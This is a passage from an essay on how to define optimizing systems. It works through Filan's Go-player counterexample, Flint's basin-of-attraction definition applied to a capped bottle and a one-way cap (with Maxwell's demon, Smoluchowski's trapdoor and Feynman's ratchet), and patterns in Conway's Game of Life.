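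The example works only against definitions that compare the result with what would happen if Filan were absent but Shin could still take over. Yudkowsky's measure allows a different baseline, in which the moves for Filan's side are random. That side would almost never win, so a win scores highly. But the win would score just as highly if Filan fell asleep and Shin played the rest of the game.

Philosophers of causation call this problem *preemption*. If one person's stone breaks a window a moment before another person's stone would have, the first stone caused the damage, although the window would have broken without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, David Lewis's 1973 theory is the best-known attempt to define causes by what would have happened without them, and Lewis later proposed a fairly radical revision after doubts about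 how it treated preemption. A definition of optimization built on the same kind of comparison predictably has trouble when there is a backup.

Philosophers still dispute whether Frankfurt's own examples succeed. Alvarez argues in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’* that they all need a mechanism that could cause a person to perform an action he can't avoid, and that this is inconsistent with what it is to act. Filan's example seems safe from this objection because Shin can put the stones on the board himself instead of making Filan play them.

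The natural response is to look at how the player chooses his moves, which doesn't depend on who is behind him. Filan had already recommended this in 2018, writing that a better theory should involve the internal details of the algorithm a system implements. His example was gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes a guess in the direction that raises its score. He calls it an optimization algorithm because he can tell that each step raises the score a little.

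### Does Flint's definition handle the Go player?

Filan thinks it does, "maybe only if I'm playing a weaker opponent". Against a weaker opponent, the game tends toward a win for Filan from many positions, and probably still would if someone moved a stone or two while he was out of the room. The game tends toward a loss if his opponent is stronger, however hard he thinks. This qualification matters because most people would say that a losing player is also trying to win and is optimizing his moves as well as he can.

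The Go example also has the same difficulty as the liver. If the system includes Shin, it tends toward a win even when Filan plays nonsense, because Shin then takes over. Flint's definition is right about the room but doesn't identify who in it is optimizing. To get an answer about Filan, we have to leave Shin outside the system. That is reasonable, since Shin does nothing in the actual game, but we have to make that choice before applying the definition.

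### Which goal the player has

A commenter on *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* doubted that the example succeeds. If Filan's ultimate goal is for his side to win, the best way to achieve it is to let Shin play, and Filan fails to optimize if he plays on himself. If he would rather play on, perhaps his goal is to win *by himself*, or to have fun. He couldn't win by himself if he were removed, so the improvement-based definition gives the right answer for that goal.

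This reply works for a player who knows Shin is there and declines his help, but not for Filan's player. Suppose Filan's player is competing for a large prize and would gladly give Shin his seat if he knew Shin was there. Then he isn't optimizing for winning by himself, and he is mistaken only about who else is in the room. The commenter recognizes that mistaken agents are a problem for this approach and gives a clearer example. Alice has lived her whole life in a room with one button. People outside have given her overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it actually destroys paintings. She loves paintings, so she presses it regularly. If we infer her goal from what the button does, we conclude that she wants to destroy paintings.

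To fix this, the commenter proposes considering all the worlds Alice might be in, given her evidence. In most worlds where a person has that much proof, the button does create paintings. To apply the same approach to the Go player, suppose a hidden master is present in only one game in a thousand. Without the player, his side then wins about 0.1% of the time, so on average he raises its chances by 69.9 points and counts as optimizing for a win. But suppose he plays at a school where a master stands behind nine players in ten. Without him, his side wins about 89% of the time, so he again lowers its chances.

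So the answer depends on which worlds we include and how probable we think each one is. The commenter sees two options. We can use one set of probabilities for every agent, but then agents with different expectations will look foolish. Or we can try to find out what each agent expects, which requires working out the concepts it uses to represent the world. The commenter calls this *ontology identification* and considers it the core problem.

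The second option fits the example better, because the player thinks he is alone and that his side would lose without him. But this version of the definition applies only to systems that represent the world, so it would exclude the bottle cap however much difference the cap makes. Applying it would mostly mean finding out what a system represents. That brings the improvement-based definition much closer to the search-based ones, which require an objective inside the system.

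Averaging over many rooms without asking what the player believes avoids that work, but it doesn't help with the cap or the liver. Most bottles have no second cap and most people have no spare liver, so the cap and the liver would still make a large difference on average.

Making a difference is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for optimizing. Filan's income depends completely on his liver, but his liver isn't optimizing his income. The Go player lowers his side's chances by staying in his seat, but he is still doing his best to win.

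## The capped bottle judged by whether states converge

An improvement-based definition compares a capped bottle with an uncapped one, whereas Flint's definition compares different starting states of the same capped bottle.

His definition of an optimizing system has two conditions. The system must have "a tendency to evolve towards" one of the configurations in a target set when it starts anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction. It must also keep that tendency toward the same target set despite perturbations. Both conditions apply to the whole system of bottle, cap and water, so they don't determine whether the cap alone is an optimizer.

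One reviewer of Flint's essay considered the second condition redundant, because the first implies that the system will head for the target again if a perturbation leaves it inside the basin. The reviewer is right about any perturbation that only moves the system from one configuration to another. But the second condition is still a useful test, because pushing the system out of the target and seeing whether it comes back is an easy way to find out whether the basin extends beyond the target.

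### Staying in a state and returning to it

Flint's program for finding the square root of two passes this test. It minimizes (x² − 2)², which is zero at √2, by repeatedly moving its guess a little way downhill. The slope of that function is 4x(x² − 2). If each step is 0.05 times the slope, a guess that starts at 1 goes to 1.2, 1.33, 1.39 and 1.41, and settles at about 1.4142. If someone overwrites the guess with 1 while the program is running, it goes through the same numbers and settles at the same answer.

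A guess of exactly 0 stays at 0 forever, because the slope there is zero. But a guess of 0.01 moves away from 0 and ends at √2. The program also stays at √2 once its guess is exactly there, but unlike 0, √2 attracts the guesses around it.

Dynamical systems theory is the mathematics of states that change over time by a fixed rule. In its terms, 0 and √2 are both *invariant*, meaning that a system that starts there stays there, but only √2 is an attractor. *Lattice Structures for Attractors I* (2013) distinguishes *forward invariant* sets, which the system never leaves, from *backward invariant* sets, which it never enters from outside.

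If a bottle cap seals perfectly, the states in which all the water is inside form an invariant set, since no molecule can leave. This set attracts no states from outside it, because no molecule can enter.

### Flint's two reasons

Flint makes the same point by listing the parts of his definition. The configuration space contains every spatial arrangement of the water molecules, inside or outside the bottle. The basin of attraction and the target set are both the set of arrangements with all the molecules inside.

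His first reason for excluding the bottle is that the target set is no smaller than the basin. The system stays among the configurations it started in and doesn't move from a wide range of them toward a few. He compares the bottle to a rock on a beach. Chemical bonds hold the rock's molecules together, so it remains a rock, but no wide range of other arrangements of its molecules tends to turn into a rock.

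Flint's second reason is that a single water molecule moved out of the bottle has no tendency to go back in. He calls this "really just the first point above restated". If stray molecules did tend to return, some configurations with a molecule outside would lead to the target, and the basin would be larger than the target set.

Flint excludes a satellite in orbit on similar grounds. If something knocks it slightly off course, it follows a new orbit and does not tend to return to the old one. Yet later in the same essay he gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a *limit cycle*, a repeating loop of states that he treats as a kind of target set. In the usual sense, a limit cycle has no other repeating loops right next to it, whereas an ideal satellite has slightly different orbits available on every side. This looks like a slip, and an easy one to make, because an undisturbed satellite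 stays in its orbit whether or not it would return after a disturbance.

### Why the basin has to be larger

Flint writes that his optimizing systems are known in dynamical systems theory as systems with one or more attractors. The reviewer agreed and concluded that the definition was not especially novel. However, the two concepts can give different answers for the capped bottle, because some mathematical definitions of an attractor don't require it to attract states from outside itself.

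Gedeon, Harker and colleagues (2015) use such a definition in *Global Dynamics for Steep Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Two Dimensions* to study networks of genes or proteins that regulate one another. They draw a diagram with a dot for each state and arrows to the states that can come next. For any set of states A, they write F(A) for all the states that can directly follow a state in A, and they call A an attractor if F(A) = A. In a diagram of a perfectly capped bottle, only "all inside" can follow "all inside", so that state counts as an attractor even though no arrow leads to it from any other state.

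For systems that change continuously, Gedeon and colleagues require an attractor to have an *attracting neighbourhood*, a region whose states all end up in its interior, away from its edge. Such a neighbourhood normally extends a little beyond the attractor. The capped bottle meets the requirement only because there are no states just outside the set in which every molecule is inside the bottle. A molecule can't be halfway through the glass or the cap, so this set has no edge and serves as its own neighbourhood.

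The mathematician Milnor defined attractors using probability. A closed set is an attractor if a randomly chosen starting point has a positive chance of ending up in it, and if no smaller closed set attracts essentially the same starting points. Suppose we scatter the ten molecules from the earlier example at random through the sealed room and then put the cap on. There is a tiny but positive chance that all ten are inside the bottle, in which case they stay there. No smaller region would do, because the molecules wander all over the interior. "All inside" therefore seems to meet both of Milnor's conditions, even though every state it "attracts" was in it from the start.

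Counting trivial cases as attractors is mathematically sound. Gedeon and colleagues want a complete list of attractors that they can combine and order, and including the trivial cases makes that list easier to work with. *Compositionality of Global Dynamics in Product and Skew-Product Systems* (2026) even counts the empty set as an attractor. *Streams and Graphs of Dynamical Systems* (2024) uses a related idea, the *global trapping region*, which the system never leaves and which attracts every state. The whole space is trivially such a region, since every state is already in it.

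Flint, by contrast, wants to separate systems that converge from those that merely persist, so he requires the basin to be strictly larger than the target set. Without this requirement, the capped bottle and the rock would both be optimizing systems. But the requirement also excludes anything that only maintains a state, such as a guard whose job is to keep things as they are.

### One configuration out of 1,024

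We can calculate exactly how far the capped bottle is from converging by counting configurations. If we record only whether each of the same ten molecules is inside or outside the bottle, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. The target set contains only the one with all ten inside.

An ordinary cap that seals perfectly lets nothing through in either direction, so the system stays in whichever configuration it starts in. If seven molecules are inside when someone screws the cap on, the same seven are inside a year later. Each of the 1,024 configurations leads only to itself, so the system ends with all the molecules inside only if it starts that way.

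An easier target doesn't help:

| Target | Configurations in the target set | Configurations that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| All ten inside | 1 | 1 |
| At least nine inside | 11 | 11 |
| At least five inside | 638 | 638 |
| Any number inside | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The last two columns are always equal, because nothing ever changes. Each of these target sets is an attractor by Gedeon and colleagues' definition, and so is every other subset of the 1,024 configurations, which makes 2¹⁰²⁴ attractors in all. None of them makes the bottle an optimizing system by Flint's definition.

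If we take the cap off, the molecules wander in and out. Given an extremely long time, they will all be inside at some point, wherever they start, but some will soon leave again. With the cap on, they are all inside only if they started there. An optimizing system has to both reach the target state and stay in it, as the bottle would if its cap let molecules in but not out.

This also explains why the cap can seem to be optimizing, which makes it a difficult case for Dovetail. In the model, an open bottle that starts with everything inside can later be in any of 1,024 configurations, while a capped one can be in only one. But that reduction appears only when the two bottles are compared. The capped bottle's own states don't converge, since 1,024 different starting configurations lead to 1,024 different final ones.

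Repeated perturbations make the failure easier to see. Suppose that once a minute somebody picks one of the ten molecules at random and moves it to the other side of the cap. If all ten start inside, the first move takes one out. The second move puts it back with probability 1/10 and otherwise takes out another. In the long run the system spends equal time in all 1,024 configurations, so all ten molecules are inside about 0.1% of the time, the same as if a coin toss decided where each molecule went. By contrast, if someone knocked out a wall every night in Flint's sealed chamber, the building crew would have repaired the house by most evenings.

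The model also helps with a vague part of the definition. One commenter pointed out that Flint doesn't explain what it means to evolve *toward* a target. The system might have to reach the target, or it might only have to get closer, which would require a measure of distance. The distinction makes no difference for an ordinary cap, because a system that starts with seven molecules inside never gets to eight, let alone ten.

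Flint also doesn't specify how much larger than the target set the basin must be. At one point he requires only a "larger" set, but elsewhere he describes the basin as broad and the target set as small. Another commenter asked whether a target with one configuration fewer than the whole space would be enough. In the model, 1,024 configurations would then lead into a set of 1,023. We could measure the narrowing in bits as log₂(1,024/1,023), or about 0.0014. If all 1,024 led to "all inside", it would be 10 bits. The first system would meet the literal definition, although few people would call it optimizing. An ordinary cap scores exactly 0, so it fails wherever we put the threshold.

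*Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* objects that "smaller" makes little sense if there are infinitely many configurations. A square-root program may converge to a neighbourhood of the root, and that neighbourhood contains as many real numbers as the whole set of positive numbers it could start from. This is a problem for any definition that counts configurations. But we can often show that the basin is larger than the target without counting, by finding a configuration outside the target that leads into the target. The square-root program has many such configurations, including 1, but the capped bottle has none, even if we record the exact position of every molecule.

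### Whether Flint chose the answer in advance

A reader at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, whose comments a colleague posted under the essay, thought both of Flint's reasons came from an arbitrary choice of basin. Flint says the basin is the set of configurations with all the water inside the bottle, and then observes that it is no larger than the target. The reader saw no reason why the basin couldn't be the set of *all* configurations, which would be larger than the target, as the definition requires.

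If we accept this, the proposed basin contains all 1,024 configurations of the model, and the definition requires the system to tend toward the target from every one of them. It does so from only one. The ordinary cap therefore still fails the definition, but now because of how the water behaves rather than the size someone chose for the basin.

The reader expected this result. They wrote that a system with a regular cap isn't an optimizing system however we define the two sets, and used a special one-way cap to show that the behaviour could be different. They suggested that a proper description should always start with a basin larger than the target, and that the system's behaviour should then determine whether it counts as an optimizing system.

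This presents the argument better than Flint does, but it is clearer still to say that the target and the way the system changes determine the basin, so nobody chooses it. The basin is every configuration that leads to the target, and we have to find out which ones those are. Flint's second reason does this for a configuration with one molecule outside the bottle. He treats it as a restatement of the first reason, but the argument depends on it, because we can learn that the basin extends no further than the target only from how stray molecules behave.

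People can also get a basin wrong, and the one Flint gives for his square-root program is too large. He includes every number the computer can store, but a guess of −1 goes to −√2, and a guess of 0 stays where it is. With the step size used above, a guess of 10 jumps to −186 and then gets further away each time. The program is still an optimizing system, because many other numbers do lead to √2. We can discover the error in its basin only by working out what the program does.

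The reader raised a harder question about what belongs to the system and what counts as a perturbation. Flint says that billiard balls rolling around a table aren't an optimizing system, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. The reader replied that without friction, and with perfectly elastic collisions, the balls would keep moving until they had all fallen into pockets. If we treat friction as an outside perturbation, the table tends toward having every ball in a pocket. Counting the table as an optimizing system for this reason seems too generous, since the definition requires the tendency to survive perturbations and friction usually stops the balls before they all reach pockets, but the reader is right that where we draw the boundary between system and perturbation can matter.

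We could change the verdict on the bottle by counting its owner as part of the system. The owner wipes up spills and refills the bottle from the tap, so the system would return to a full bottle after many kinds of accident. It would also do so without a cap, though the owner would have to clean up and refill it more often.

### Shaken water settles level

Another commenter argued that anyone can make a system converge by adding variables to its configuration space. The variables can be unrelated to the system, as long as they all go to zero at the next step. This makes the basin as large as we like while the target set stays the same size, so any system can look like an arbitrarily powerful optimizer.

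We can try this by giving the system of ten molecules ten dummy variables, each of which starts at 0 or 1 and then becomes 0. There are now 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 configurations. The target is the single configuration with all ten molecules inside and all ten dummies at 0. Every configuration with the molecules inside leads to it, whatever the dummies were at the start, so the basin contains 1,024 configurations. The capped bottle now appears to be an optimizing system, because the basin is larger than the target and the system recovers if someone scrambles the dummies.

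Flint could reply that the dummies don't exist. He insists that a system's configurations should be physical, such as the positions of its atoms, and a bottle of water has no spare variables that reset to zero.

If someone shakes a half-full capped bottle and puts it down, the water sloshes for a few seconds and then settles flat by itself. Let the target be "all the water inside, with a level surface". The basin includes every state with all the water inside, whatever the shape of its surface, so it is much larger than the target. The system returns to the target after each shake, so the capped bottle is an optimizing system for this target under Flint's definition.

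This is less of a problem than it sounds, because Flint already accepts the ball in the valley, and settling water is much like it. Gravity pulls the water down and internal friction uses up its motion. But it means we have to name a target when we ask whether a capped bottle is an optimizing system. The Applied Physics Laboratory reader made the same point about satellites. Thin air slows a low satellite until it comes down, so it converges on being "a scorched pile of junk" on the ground. It converges on a particular orbit only if it has rockets to correct its course. Similarly, a slightly leaky bottle in a dry room tends toward being empty over a long enough time.

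We still need a way to avoid counting convergence to "level" as convergence to "all inside". The simplest is to perturb the two parts of the target separately. The surface becomes level again after we tilt or shake the bottle, but if we take out a spoonful of water, it stays out. The dummy variables fail in the same way, because scrambling them has no lasting effect but moving a molecule does. This fits Flint's own account, in which robustness depends on how many dimensions we can perturb a system along, and how far, before it stops tending toward its target. He wasn't sure whether dynamical systems theory covers attractors that work along only some dimensions, but the reviewer replied that they are completely standard.

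The cap lets the system recover from harder shakes. Without it, a hard shake would throw water out of the bottle, and that water wouldn't come back. The cap therefore widens the basin, much as a higher rim would widen the basin of a valley. It is a useful part of a system that converges, but only gravity and friction level the water.

How strongly the water converges depends on what we count. A flat surface is extremely rare among possible surface shapes, but if we count the exact position and speed of every molecule, still water is far more common than sloshing water. This is because sloshing turns into heat, and slightly warmer, still water has far more microscopic arrangements. Two commenters seem to have disagreed about Flint's definition because they counted different things. One counted microscopic arrangements and argued that no closed physical system could satisfy the definition,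 since entropy always increases and the target set will therefore never be smaller than the basin. The other counted temperature patterns and argued that a metal bar satisfies it just by reaching an even temperature, so that every closed system is trivially an optimizing system for higher entropy.

Flint concludes that the universe, as it moves toward maximum entropy, is at best an extremely weak optimizing system. Nearly all of its possible configurations are already close to maximum entropy, so the target is almost as large as the basin. By the same reasoning, settling water would be a weak optimizing system too. The commenter who proposed the dummy variables suggested requiring the simplest configuration space that describes the system. They expected observers to still disagree about which space is simplest, and hoped, without much confidence, for a proof that their answers could differ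 only by a limited amount.

This disagreement doesn't matter for the plain target "all the water inside". If we add the shape of the surface, the temperature and any number of dummy variables to the model, each of the 1,024 configurations becomes a large group of more detailed ones. A detailed configuration with three molecules outside can change in many ways, but the same three molecules stay outside. The basin of "all inside" is therefore still no larger than "all inside" itself. It can be larger only if the target also includes one of the added variables, as it did with the level surface.

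## A cap that lets water in but not out

An ordinary cap fails Flint's definition because a molecule that gets out of the bottle doesn't come back. The Applied Physics Laboratory reader imagined a sealed room containing a bottle whose cap is made of a special material that water molecules can cross only from the outside. Molecules in the bottle stay there, as they would under any cap. Those outside bounce around the room until each eventually hits the cap, goes through and can't get out again.

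All the water ends up in the bottle wherever it started, so the bottle, cap and water form an optimizing system. But the cap looks as inert as an ordinary one, and it doesn't find stray molecules or pull them in. The definition is appealing partly because it excludes bottle caps, so it seems odd that changing a cap's material is enough to include it.

### Ten molecules and a one-way cap

We can put this cap on the bottle from the 1,024-configuration model. Suppose that in each short step of time, every molecule outside the bottle has a probability of 0.0005 (an invented figure) of going through the cap. If all ten start outside, the first one takes 1/(10 × 0.0005) = 200 steps to enter on average, because any of the ten can be first. The second takes about 222 steps and the last takes 2,000. The average total is

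2,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 5,900 steps.

If seven molecules are inside at the start, the other three take about 3,700 steps to enter. All 1,024 configurations lead to the one with every molecule inside, and the water then stays there, so the narrowing is the full 10 bits.

The tendency also persists despite some interference. Suppose somebody occasionally picks a molecule at random and moves it to the other side of the cap. If this happens once every 20,000 steps on average, all ten molecules are inside about 90% of the time, because a removed molecule returns after about 2,000 steps. If it happens once every 200 steps, they are all inside only about 2% of the time. With an ordinary cap, they are all inside 0.1% of the time in the long run, however rare the interference.

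A full bottle with a one-way cap behaves exactly like a full bottle with an ordinary cap until a water molecule gets out, so nobody could tell the two caps apart just by watching the water stay in.

### Smoluchowski's trapdoor and Feynman's ratchet

Physicists have studied devices like this for more than a century, because one that worked unaided would break the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that the entropy of an isolated system doesn't fall. The one-way cap would gather vapour from the room into a one-litre bottle, raising the pressure inside. Someone could let the vapour push a piston on its way out, wait for the bottle to refill, and repeat this indefinitely, with all the work coming from the heat of the room.

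Earman and Norton (1998), in *Exorcist XIV*, trace the idea to James Clerk Maxwell's 1867 letter about a tiny being, later known as Maxwell's demon, who opens and closes a door between two chambers of gas to sort the fast molecules from the slow ones. In 1912, the physicist Marian Smoluchowski considered replacing the being with a mechanism. One of his examples, which closely resembles the one-way cap, was a microscopic hole in a wall with a one-way valve or a ring of little elastic hairs to let particles through in only one direction.

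Smoluchowski thought the device would fail. The spring that holds the valve shut has to be weak enough for a single particle to push it open. But a flap on a spring that weak can also swing open from its own thermal motion, and particles then go back through the hole. He concluded that the device would need a very different kind of valve, without such fluctuations, and he saw no way to make one.

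Richard Feynman later described a similar machine, which Silagadze analyzes in detail in *Maxwell's demon through the looking glass*. It has an axle with vanes at one end, inside a box of gas, and a toothed wheel at the other. Molecules hit the vanes at random and jolt the axle both ways. A pawl, a small catch that a spring presses against the teeth, is supposed to let the wheel turn in only one direction.

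Suppose that lifting the pawl over a tooth takes an energy ε. In a simple version of the calculation, the gas in the box supplies this energy and moves the wheel forward at a rate proportional to e^(−ε/kT₁), where T₁ is the temperature of the gas and k is Boltzmann's constant. But the pawl also jumps by itself, at a rate proportional to e^(−ε/kT₂), where T₂ is its own temperature, and the wheel can then slip back. If the two temperatures are equal, the rates are too, so the wheel jiggles with no net motion. If ε is 5kT₁ and the pawl is at half the temperature of the gas, forward moves are about 148 times as common as backward ones.

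### A simulated trapdoor

It isn't obvious that the leaks through a flap should exactly cancel the gains. *The Fight Against the Second Law of Thermodynamics* raises this question and asks for an answer that uses only the basic laws of motion and mathematics, because statistical mechanics already has the second law built into it.

*Maxwell's Demon, Rectifiers, and the Second Law* (Skordos and Zurek, 1991) reports a computer simulation that meets this standard. Molecules in two equal chambers moved and collided like billiard balls on a flat surface. The opening between the chambers was covered by a sliding door that could open only to the left.

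They first maintained a density difference between the chambers by moving molecules that reached the outer wall of one chamber into the other. With 500 molecules, the flow was 22 times as large when the denser gas pushed the door open as when it pushed the door shut. With 100 molecules, it was 17 times as large. So the door worked as a one-way valve while something outside the gas maintained the difference.

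Then they ran the door with 20 molecules without intervening. The left chamber held 48.6% of the molecules on average, whereas it would have filled up if the door had still worked. An evenly spread gas would have had 48.4% there, slightly less than half because the door takes up some of the space on the left. Skordos and Zurek also ran a version with a second, uncovered hole in the wall. They did not find the steady flow back through this hole that a door pumping molecules to the left would have caused.

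In a further experiment, they made the door much lighter and cooled it by repeatedly halving its speed when it was nearly closed and giving the lost energy back to the molecules. The door's average temperature fell to 11 K, while the gas averaged 270 K. The left chamber then held about 76% of the molecules, even with the second hole open. The program moved this heat without a power source, which a real refrigerator would need. As Silagadze points out, the refrigerator's entropy would rise to make up for the fall in the gas's entropy.

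### The same flap on the bottle

The simulated chambers were equal in volume, but the bottle takes up only one litre of a 1,000-litre room, so in equilibrium each molecule is inside it 0.1% of the time. This requires a molecule inside to be 999 times as likely to cross the cap in each step as a molecule outside. If the probability of entering is 0.0005, the probability of leaving is 0.4995. A stiffer flap would reduce both probabilities but leave their ratio the same.

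| Cap | Chance of entering per step | Chance of leaving per step | Long-run chance that all ten are inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 1 if they started there, otherwise 0 |
| Perfect one-way | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaky one-way | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | 0.39 |
| Flap at the temperature of the gas | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Stiffer flap at the same temperature | 0.000005 | 0.004995 | 10⁻³⁰ |

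An uncooled flap is therefore no better than an open bottle in the long run. Even if all ten molecules start inside, the chance that they are all still there after one step is about 0.1%. An ordinary cap keeps the molecules in because it is much too stiff for them to push open, but for the same reason it can't let any in.

A cooled door works more like the leaky one-way cap. With that cap, all ten molecules are inside 39% of the time, and at least nine are inside 77% of the time. Flint doesn't explain how reliable a tendency has to be, which didn't matter for the ordinary cap but does here. The definition alone doesn't settle whether this is a tendency toward a full bottle, but it seems reasonable to call it one, since the chance of all ten being inside with an uncooled flap is 10⁻³⁰.

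### Could some other material do it?

Norton's *The Simplest Exorcism of Maxwell's Demon* gives a general argument against one-way caps, which applies to the special material the reader specified as well as to a flap. It uses *phase space*, in which each point gives the position and momentum of every part of a system. According to Liouville's theorem, a result in classical mechanics, any set of states keeps the same volume in phase space as the states change over time. A working one-way cap would have to compress nearly all the states of the vapour into the few in which the vapour is in the bottle, and keep them there.

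For ten molecules at a fixed temperature, those few states make up 10⁻³⁰ of the volume. This is a reduction of 99.7 bits, the same score an ordinary cap gets on Yudkowsky's measure. The ordinary cap gets it for keeping in molecules that were already in the bottle when someone screwed it on, whereas a one-way cap would have to cause the reduction.

Norton assumes that the device ends in the state it started in and doesn't interact with anything else. Philosophers dispute how much the theorem rules out. *What Chains Does Liouville's Theorem Put on Maxwell's Demon?* (2011) reports an argument that the theorem only restricts such devices, and argues that the restrictions are even weaker than that. One version of the reported argument allows the device to end in a different state, and Norton replies that thermal fluctuations would probably get in the way there too. The dispute doesn't help a simple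 flap, which is supposed to end up shut, as it began.

An object that changes in the process can collect water. Without a power supply, silica gel in an open bottle takes up vapour from a sealed room. But it gives off heat as it does so, and once saturated it has to be dried before it can collect more.

Norton's argument also affects how we should read Flint's definition, which describes optimizing systems as physically closed. Under classical mechanics, a closed system can't squeeze a large set of exact states, specified down to every atom, into a much smaller one. A ball still counts as converging on the bottom of a valley because we track only its position. The differences between its starting points survive in the tiny motions of the ground and the air. Flint doesn't discuss this result, known as Liouville's theorem, but he recognizes in *The ground of optimization* that any sealed system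 eventually runs down. He suggests either assuming an external power source or requiring the system to tend toward its target states only up to some time T. With a power source, a refrigerated one-way cap would count as part of an optimizing system. A time limit wouldn't make an uncooled flap qualify, because it never starts to collect water.

### One-way devices that work

*The Fight Against the Second Law of Thermodynamics* compares the mechanical demon to the one-way valve on most inflatable objects. When someone blows up a beach ball, their breath pushes the valve open, and the higher pressure inside then holds it shut. A large valve also loses its motion to friction, so it doesn't keep swinging open as a microscopic one would. But even an excellent valve won't inflate a ball in still air, because nothing pushes more air in than out.

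A fish trap has a wide funnel that leads to a narrow hole, and it needs no moving parts. *Deployable micro-traps to sequester motile bacteria* describes a version 150 micrometres across. The designers printed the traps in arrays of 300, released them into liquid and used them to collect bacteria, which supplied the energy by swimming. The equilibrium argument implies that the same traps wouldn't concentrate dead bacteria, which only drift with the thermal motion of the liquid.

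Whether a one-way cap could be passive depends on what passes through it. A rigid funnel is fully passive, yet a funnel, a container and swimming bacteria can together converge on a full container because the bacteria supply the energy. Water vapour at the same temperature as the cap can't do this, so the energy has to come from another source.

Sand can converge without a valve. Silagadze describes two connected chambers of sand on a shaker. The grains normally spread evenly, but if the shaking slows below a critical frequency, most of them settle in one chamber. This doesn't break the second law of thermodynamics, because the grains turn motion into heat when they collide and the shaker keeps supplying more motion. The American Physical Society describes a working ratchet that a group at Twente built with grains in place of molecules. The ratchet wastes much of its energy as heat and sound.

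### Flint's exchange about evaporation

Flint considered a system similar to the one-way cap after a commenter, Chantiel, misread his example. Chantiel pictured an upturned bottle cap holding water. The water would evaporate, so the cap would tend to become dry from a wide range of starting states, and it would seem to meet Flint's definition of an optimizer after all.

Chantiel expected Flint to dismiss evaporation as a mere rise in entropy, and replied that in a sealed container the vapour might condense into a puddle elsewhere with the same entropy as the original water. Chantiel thought evaporation would still raise the total entropy by releasing heat into the surroundings, but people and robots also do this whenever they work. This is a good reply to anyone who would exclude a system just for raising the entropy of its surroundings, since that rule would exclude every optimizer we know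 of.

Flint agreed that a container would be an optimizing system by his definition if it evaporated water poured anywhere into it and condensed that water in a central area. He compared it to a ball rolling down a hill, which also counts and also has "nothing resembling agency". Such a container needs something to keep the centre cooler than the rest, much as the trapdoor needs a cold door.

He then explained that he had meant a cap on a bottle, and that if someone moved a molecule outside, the cap "would not act to put it back inside". This wording is slightly misleading, because the one-way cap in the thought experiment doesn't act to put a molecule back either. The molecule gets back in by its own motion. The definition requires only that the water returns, whether or not the cap causes it to.

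### Whether the definition should include this cap

The two caps differ in their effect on water outside the bottle and in their energy needs. An ordinary cap can hold water in a bottle for years without using energy, but a one-way cap for vapour needs a supply of energy, and somewhere to release heat, for as long as it collects water. The thought experiment obscures this requirement by calling the material special. A real one-way cap would probably need a refrigerator, and few people would consider it as inert as a piece of plastic.

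A definition of *optimizing systems* therefore doesn't seem faulty for including the one-way cap. Flint had already accepted the ball in the valley, and a bottle that refills itself from the surrounding air is at least as good a case. Dovetail observes that most people care about optimization because it is in some way unusual, surprising or impressive. A one-way cap that worked without power would astonish physicists, so by this standard it is a better example than the ball.

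Calling the cap an *optimizer* would be a bigger step, but there is some case for it. If someone fitted the one-way cap upside down, water could get out but not in, and all 1,024 configurations would lead to an empty bottle. So changing the cap redirects the whole system, as changing Filan's mind would redirect his pursuit of money and changing his liver would not. Turning an ordinary cap upside down has no such effect, so if this test is right, only the one-way cap has a special role in its system.

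The one-way cap has only two possible targets, and switching between them means turning the whole cap over. Flint's example of a retargetable system is a robot that moves a vase to a chosen place. Changing a few of the robot's memory registers is enough to make it choose a different place. Making the cap collect exactly six molecules, or fill another bottle across the room, would require building a different device.

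This difference would matter to Filan's inspector, because a controller that keeps returning to the same outcome after disturbances might contain something like the robot or only a one-way valve with a power supply. Flint's definition includes both, so the inspector would also have to find out how easily the controller could be redirected and to how many different outcomes.

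## A block in Conway's Game of Life

Deciding whether a real bottle cap counts as an optimizer can take a lot of physics, such as working out whether a tiny flap could ever act as a valve. Conway's Game of Life has much simpler physics. It takes place on an unlimited grid of square cells, each either alive or dead, and each with eight neighbours. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.

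The Game of Life has no randomness, so anyone can check by hand what a starting position leads to. Its rules don't divide the cells into an agent and its environment, so anyone who wants that division has to define it. Two different boards can also become the same board at the next step, which can't happen to the exact states of a closed system in classical mechanics.

### Block, glider and eater

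*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* matches several of Flint's examples with Life patterns. A *block* is a 2-by-2 square of live cells. Each cell survives because it has three live neighbours, and no dead cell nearby becomes live because none has more than two. The post compares the block to a bottle cap and counts neither as an optimizing system, because a block produces no outcome more specific than its own existence and is easy to disturb.

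A *glider* is a group of five live cells that travels diagonally across the board. The post compares it to a satellite in orbit, because neither returns to its old course after being redirected. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* sorts perturbations of a glider by whether they destroy it. Flint's definition instead requires a return to the old course, and a glider can survive a perturbation without returning.

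An *eater* is a still pattern that destroys certain gliders that run into it and is left undamaged. The post compares it to a ball in a valley and counts both as optimizing systems, since boards that start with different gliders all end up with only the eater. It also describes a hypothetical mobile eater that moves around searching for patterns to consume, as a counterpart to the ball in a valley with Flint's robot.

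### Putting a pattern into a context

The post defines a *pattern* as any state of the whole board, or in other words a function that assigns "alive" or "dead" to every pair of whole-number coordinates. A pattern is finite if it has finitely many live cells. The agent p is a finite pattern. Its surroundings are a *context* c, which is also a pattern, because the agent and its world are made of the same cells. A third pattern, the *mask* m, marks where the agent replaces whatever the context had there. The operation that combines them is *instantiation*, and it produces the board

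c_m(p)(i, j) = p(i, j) if m(i, j) is true, and c(i, j) otherwise.

By default, the mask covers the agent's live cells and every cell that touches one of them. For a block, this is a 4-by-4 square containing the block and a ring of twelve dead cells. The mask matters only at the start. After that, the ordinary rules apply to the whole board, and nothing tracks which cells belonged to the agent.

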